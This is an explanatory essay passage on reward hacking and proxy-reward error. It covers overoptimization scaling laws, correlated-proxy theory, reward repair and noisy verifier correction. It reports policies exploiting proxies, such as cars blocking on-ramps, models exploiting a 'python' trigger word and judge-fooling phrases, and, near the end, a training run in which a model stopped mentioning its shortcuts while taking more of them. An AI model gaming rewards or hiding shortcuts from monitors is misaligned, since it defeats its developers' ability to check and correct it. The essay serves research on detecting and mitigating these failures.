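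This requires a way to tell which scores are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses disagreement to identify them. The method trains several models to estimate the value of each action, collects reward ratings from several annotators, and discounts actions on which either the models or the annotators disagree. In small grid worlds, it reduced reward hacking (earning a high proxy reward while failing at the real task) by up to 93.6%. However, the annotators were simulated, and the method assumes that errors are larger where disagreement is greater. That assumption fails for clickbait if every model has learned from clicks, because the models will all agree on a score that is too high.

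### When the error has heavy tails

Normally distributed errors do relatively little harm because very large ones are extremely rare. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, as they are for the sizes of insurance claims or cities. If the error has heavier tails than the true value, an extreme score is much more likely to come from a huge error than from a huge true value.

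When the true value is normal with variance 1, an exact formula describes the effect:

expected true value at score s = −g′(s)/g(s),

where g is the density of the scores. The right-hand side is the rate at which the logarithm of the density falls as the score rises. Normal errors make the density fall ever faster, so higher scores always mean higher value. With heavy tails, the fall slows down, and so the expected value drops back towards zero. The table compares three kinds of error, all with mean 0 and variance 1. The heavy-tailed one is a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

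| Score | Normal error | Two-sided exponential error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

With heavy-tailed error, the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates has an expected true value of about 0.3, and the highest-scoring of a million only about 0.06. Stronger selection therefore gains almost nothing over a random choice, although the top proxy score keeps rising. With normal error, the expected true values would be 2.7 and 3.4.

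An ordinary clean set would hardly reveal the difference. In all three cases, the score has a correlation of 0.71 with the true value, and at a score of 3 the normal and heavy-tailed errors look the same. Under the heavy-tailed error, only about one example in 4,500 scores above 10, so a random clean set of 500 would probably contain none.

If the proxy's error is independent of the true value, selecting by the proxy may do no better than picking at random, but it cannot do worse on average. It can do worse only if the largest errors occur where the true value is low, as they do with bait.

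### Rewards that stop tracking their goal

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn more reward, and is a powerful way to search for high scores. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For language models, the reward often comes from a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how proxy rewards fail under optimisation. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the source of true scores and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. As they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose, levelled off and then fell. When the optimisation consisted of picking the best of n answers, they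 modelled the true score as d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model and α and β are fitted coefficients. This score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this pattern into a definition of reward hacking. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy reward is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

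The requirement of a positive correlation excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The comparison with the base policy distinguishes hacking from an improvement that is smaller than the proxy predicted. The normal example therefore involves no hacking, since the pick is always better than average. Under this definition, the two rewards can still differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches, and hacking usually starts in those situations.

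In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is higher when total commuting time is lower, and the proxy is average speed. Under human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the policy trained on speed makes the autonomous cars block the on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so data on human driving contain almost nothing about what happens when they do.

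### Staying near a reference policy

One response is to let the policy improve on the proxy without moving far from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far it moves with the χ² divergence. For each situation and action, they compare how often it occurs under the new policy and under the base policy. If the ratio of the two frequencies is w, then χ² is the average of (w − 1)² under the base policy. They prove that

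gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy.

The proxy reward is the sum of a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it under the base policy. Changing the policy can raise the average of that remainder by at most √χ² times its standard deviation. Any further gain in proxy reward must come from the true reward.

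The normal example shows how cautious the bound is. Its correlation is 0.71, and choosing the best of n candidates gives χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1.

| Number of candidates | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in score, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.63 | 2.51 |
| Guaranteed gain in true value | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.01 | None |
| Actual gain in true value | 0.40 | 0.73 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.77 |

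The guarantee is strongest at four candidates and disappears beyond 12, even though the actual gain keeps growing. It has to be this conservative because it assumes nothing about the error except the correlation. A developer who knows only that r is 0.71 cannot rule out rare cases where the score is badly wrong.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments. Besides traffic, they used a simulated pandemic, where the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, and insulin treatment, where it put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The fourth environment was a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The fifth was a toy world where a robot waters tomatoes and can stand in a sprinkler from which they all look watered. In all five, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under the base policy,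 but optimising it without restraint made the true reward worse.

The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better. The action penalty, the usual one for language models, penalises the KL divergence between the two policies' choices at each step. The visit penalty uses the χ² divergence between how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Action penalty | Visit penalty | Trained on true reward |
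|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The action penalty did not help with insulin because small changes in action add up. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose goes far outside the healthy range. For a language model that answers a single prompt, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, so only the choice between KL and χ² matters. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to give different results for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

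Staying close to the base policy also limits how much a policy can gain. In the pandemic simulation, the visit penalty achieved only about a tenth of the improvement possible with the true reward, compared with more than four-fifths in the traffic and insulin simulations. These results use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward. A developer who tuned the strength this way would need true labels for the optimised policy as well as the base policy. The paper's theory suggests a strength of √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward.

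### Why an old clean set stops covering the cases that matter

A clean set represents the population it was drawn from, which optimisation then changes. Suppose only 0.1% of pages are bait. A random clean set of 500 pages then has a 61% chance of containing none, and a correction fitted to it would appear to work very well. Yet an engine that picks the most clickable of 1,000 candidates would still show bait on 63% of queries.

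Labelling more random pages is an inefficient way to find the problem. Giving more weight to the clean cases that resemble the new ones also helps little. By a standard approximation, n reweighted labels are worth about n/(1 + χ²) fresh ones. If the system picks the best of 100 candidates, χ² is about 49, so 500 old labels are worth about ten new ones. If the optimised system produces something that never occurred before, such as cars parked on an on-ramp, reweighting cannot make up for the missing cases.

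Researchers have measured similar shifts in verifiers, the programs or models that check a language model's answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. In another example, a model trained on its own majority vote, receiving a reward for each answer that matched its most common one. The rewards' accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 training steps, while the reward itself kept rising. An audit before training would have approved the verifier based on weak models' answers and the majority-vote reward based on its accuracy at the start of the run.

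Clean labels therefore have to be collected as optimisation changes the policy. The most useful ones cover what the current policy does, especially where it scores highly, and they have to come from people or tests that the policy's outputs cannot mislead.

### Repairing the reward between rounds of training

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, built a method around this idea. Preference-Based Reward Repair starts with a reward that a person has written and adds a learned correction:

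repaired reward = proxy reward + g(situation, action, next situation).

Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy to maximise the current repaired reward.
2. Record what this policy does and what a reference policy does, such as one that imitates a few human drivers.
3. Ask which of the two recordings is better, for many pairs.
4. Refit g, a neural network, to all the preferences so far, and start again.

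If the current policy exploits the reward, the exploit appears in the recordings and people can reject it. When the next policy finds another exploit, the next round covers that too. Like the small adapter for expert preferences described earlier, the method needs fewer labels because it learns only the difference between the proxy and the truth.

A preference says which recording is better but not which score is wrong. Suppose the proxy gives 10 points to a recording in which cars block the on-ramp and 6 to one of normal driving, and the rater prefers normal driving. The correction could raise the second score or lower the first. Raising the score of normal driving would also reward whatever mistakes the drivers in that recording made. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the usual preference loss:

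loss = preference loss + λ₁ × (average squared correction where the proxy ranked the pair correctly) + λ₂ × (average squared correction to the preferred recording where it did not).

The first penalty discourages changes to the proxy where it already agrees with the rater. The second penalises raising the score of the good recording more than lowering the score of the bad one. The weights on both penalties shrink over the rounds, so that a proxy that undervalues good behaviour can still be corrected.

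They also prove that if the policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. By then, the preferences include comparisons between the two, and the repaired reward is consistent with all of them. Since the policy maximises that reward, the reference cannot score higher, so the preferences cannot favour the reference. The proof makes two strong assumptions about human raters, that they make no mistakes and that they judge each recording by how far its actions fall short of the best ones.

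The experiments used the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato environments. A simulated rater supplied the preferences, usually choosing the recording with the higher true reward. After the first round of preferences, no alternative significantly beat the repaired reward in any environment. After the second, the repaired reward produced much better policies than every alternative, except in traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. It also did better than training on the unrepaired proxy with a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, and it worked even with a randomly initialised reference.

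The choice of comparisons matters as much as the correction itself. One alternative also added a learned correction to the proxy, but it collected preferences on the pairs its reward models disagreed about most, instead of comparing the current policy with the reference. It did worse, even with many preferences. When given the new loss, it caught up only in traffic. Repair with the ordinary preference loss was less stable and wrongly raised the reward for some of the reference policy's poor actions.

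Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tested whether the repair lasted by optimising the final reward for longer without collecting new preferences. The traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. The repair had covered the policies that appeared during the rounds of preference collection, and longer training produced others. Each environment had only three runs, and the simulated rater knew the true reward. A person who saw the tomatoes from inside the sprinkler might well prefer the wrong recording, and more rounds would not correct that.

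### Verifiers with known error rates

Verifiers are the closest link between this problem and the label-noise methods of the earlier sections. Many language models now learn mathematics and programming from a verifier, a program that gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails. The reward is a proxy label for correctness, and training maximises it. A simple verifier may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and a unit test may accept a faulty program.

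If the error rates depend only on whether the answer is correct, the theory of class-conditional noise applies. A correct answer receives an average reward of 1 − ρ₊, and a wrong one receives ρ₋. The difference is J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, the same factor that compressed the click probabilities. The usual method for training these models samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Subtracting the average removes the constant ρ₋ and leaves a signal J times as strong as it would be with a perfect verifier. If J is positive, the model should still improve, but more slowly. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

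Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two verifiers on a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was 0.90. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was 0.50. Models can tolerate a good deal of random error in their rewards. In one experiment, a Qwen model reached 72.0% accuracy after training with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, which the theory does not predict.

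Backward correction, described earlier for training losses, replaces the reward with (reward − ρ₋)/J. With the click example's flip rates, a pass is worth 1.8 and a fail −0.2, so the average gap between correct and wrong answers returns to 1. But the training method also divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which undoes any constant shift or stretch. A group with rewards of 1.8 and −0.2 gets the same training signal as one with rewards of 1 and 0. The correction changes the numbers but not what the model learns to prefer, which is the same problem as halving every score in the selection example. Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, therefore apply their corrections after the division.

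Forward correction needs only ρ₊, the rate at which the verifier rejects correct answers. A developer can keep estimating it during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second, small verifier. When Cai and colleagues made a verifier reject correct answers in certain formats, forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, their corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of reward models from a labelled sample and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

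These methods repair errors that the model does not learn to cause. When wrong answer keys matched the model's typical mistakes, forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction on a verifier whose false positives the model can exploit.

There are good reasons to expect failure in that case. Egashira and colleagues, whose experiment the survey also describes, used a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with it had a success rate of 0.6% on arithmetic tasks, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate verifier. Suppose 1% of answers contain the word at the start of training. The verifier then accepts about 1% of wrong answers, J is 0.99, and a correction based on these rates changes almost nothing. Once every answer contains the word, the verifier accepts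 everything and J is 0. No correction to the rewards can then separate right answers from wrong ones, even if the developer measures the new rates perfectly.

The initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much damage training will do. In the same experiments, the damage depended on how much the trigger raised an answer's reward, multiplied by how often the model used it at the start. The model never exploited a trigger that worked only half the time, presumably because solving the problems earned more reward. In another experiment, leaky tests accepted many faulty programs, but the model did not learn to write more of them, and its accuracy on new problems was unaffected.

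Fresh true labels help against exploitable errors, but it can take many of them. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at every tenth step, training that had stalled before was only delayed. Preventing the worst collapses required the perfect verifier at every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger. In another experiment, retraining a judge on the phrases that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses, but a new search found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. In a third, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

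### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Optimisation can also damage the evidence a developer would use to make a repair. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model takes a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, its reasoning often mentions it. These mentions are a proxy label for shortcuts that is easy to collect, but they stop being informative if training rewards the model for leaving them out.

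*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

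Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

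The proxy's false-negative rate more than tripled during training. A developer who had measured it at the start would have estimated the total number of shortcuts by dividing the number mentioned by 0.888. By the end, the correct divisor was 0.636, so the old correction would have missed 28% of the shortcuts. Google could measure the change because it also looked for shortcuts in the solutions, which gave it a second label that did not depend on what the model wrote about itself.
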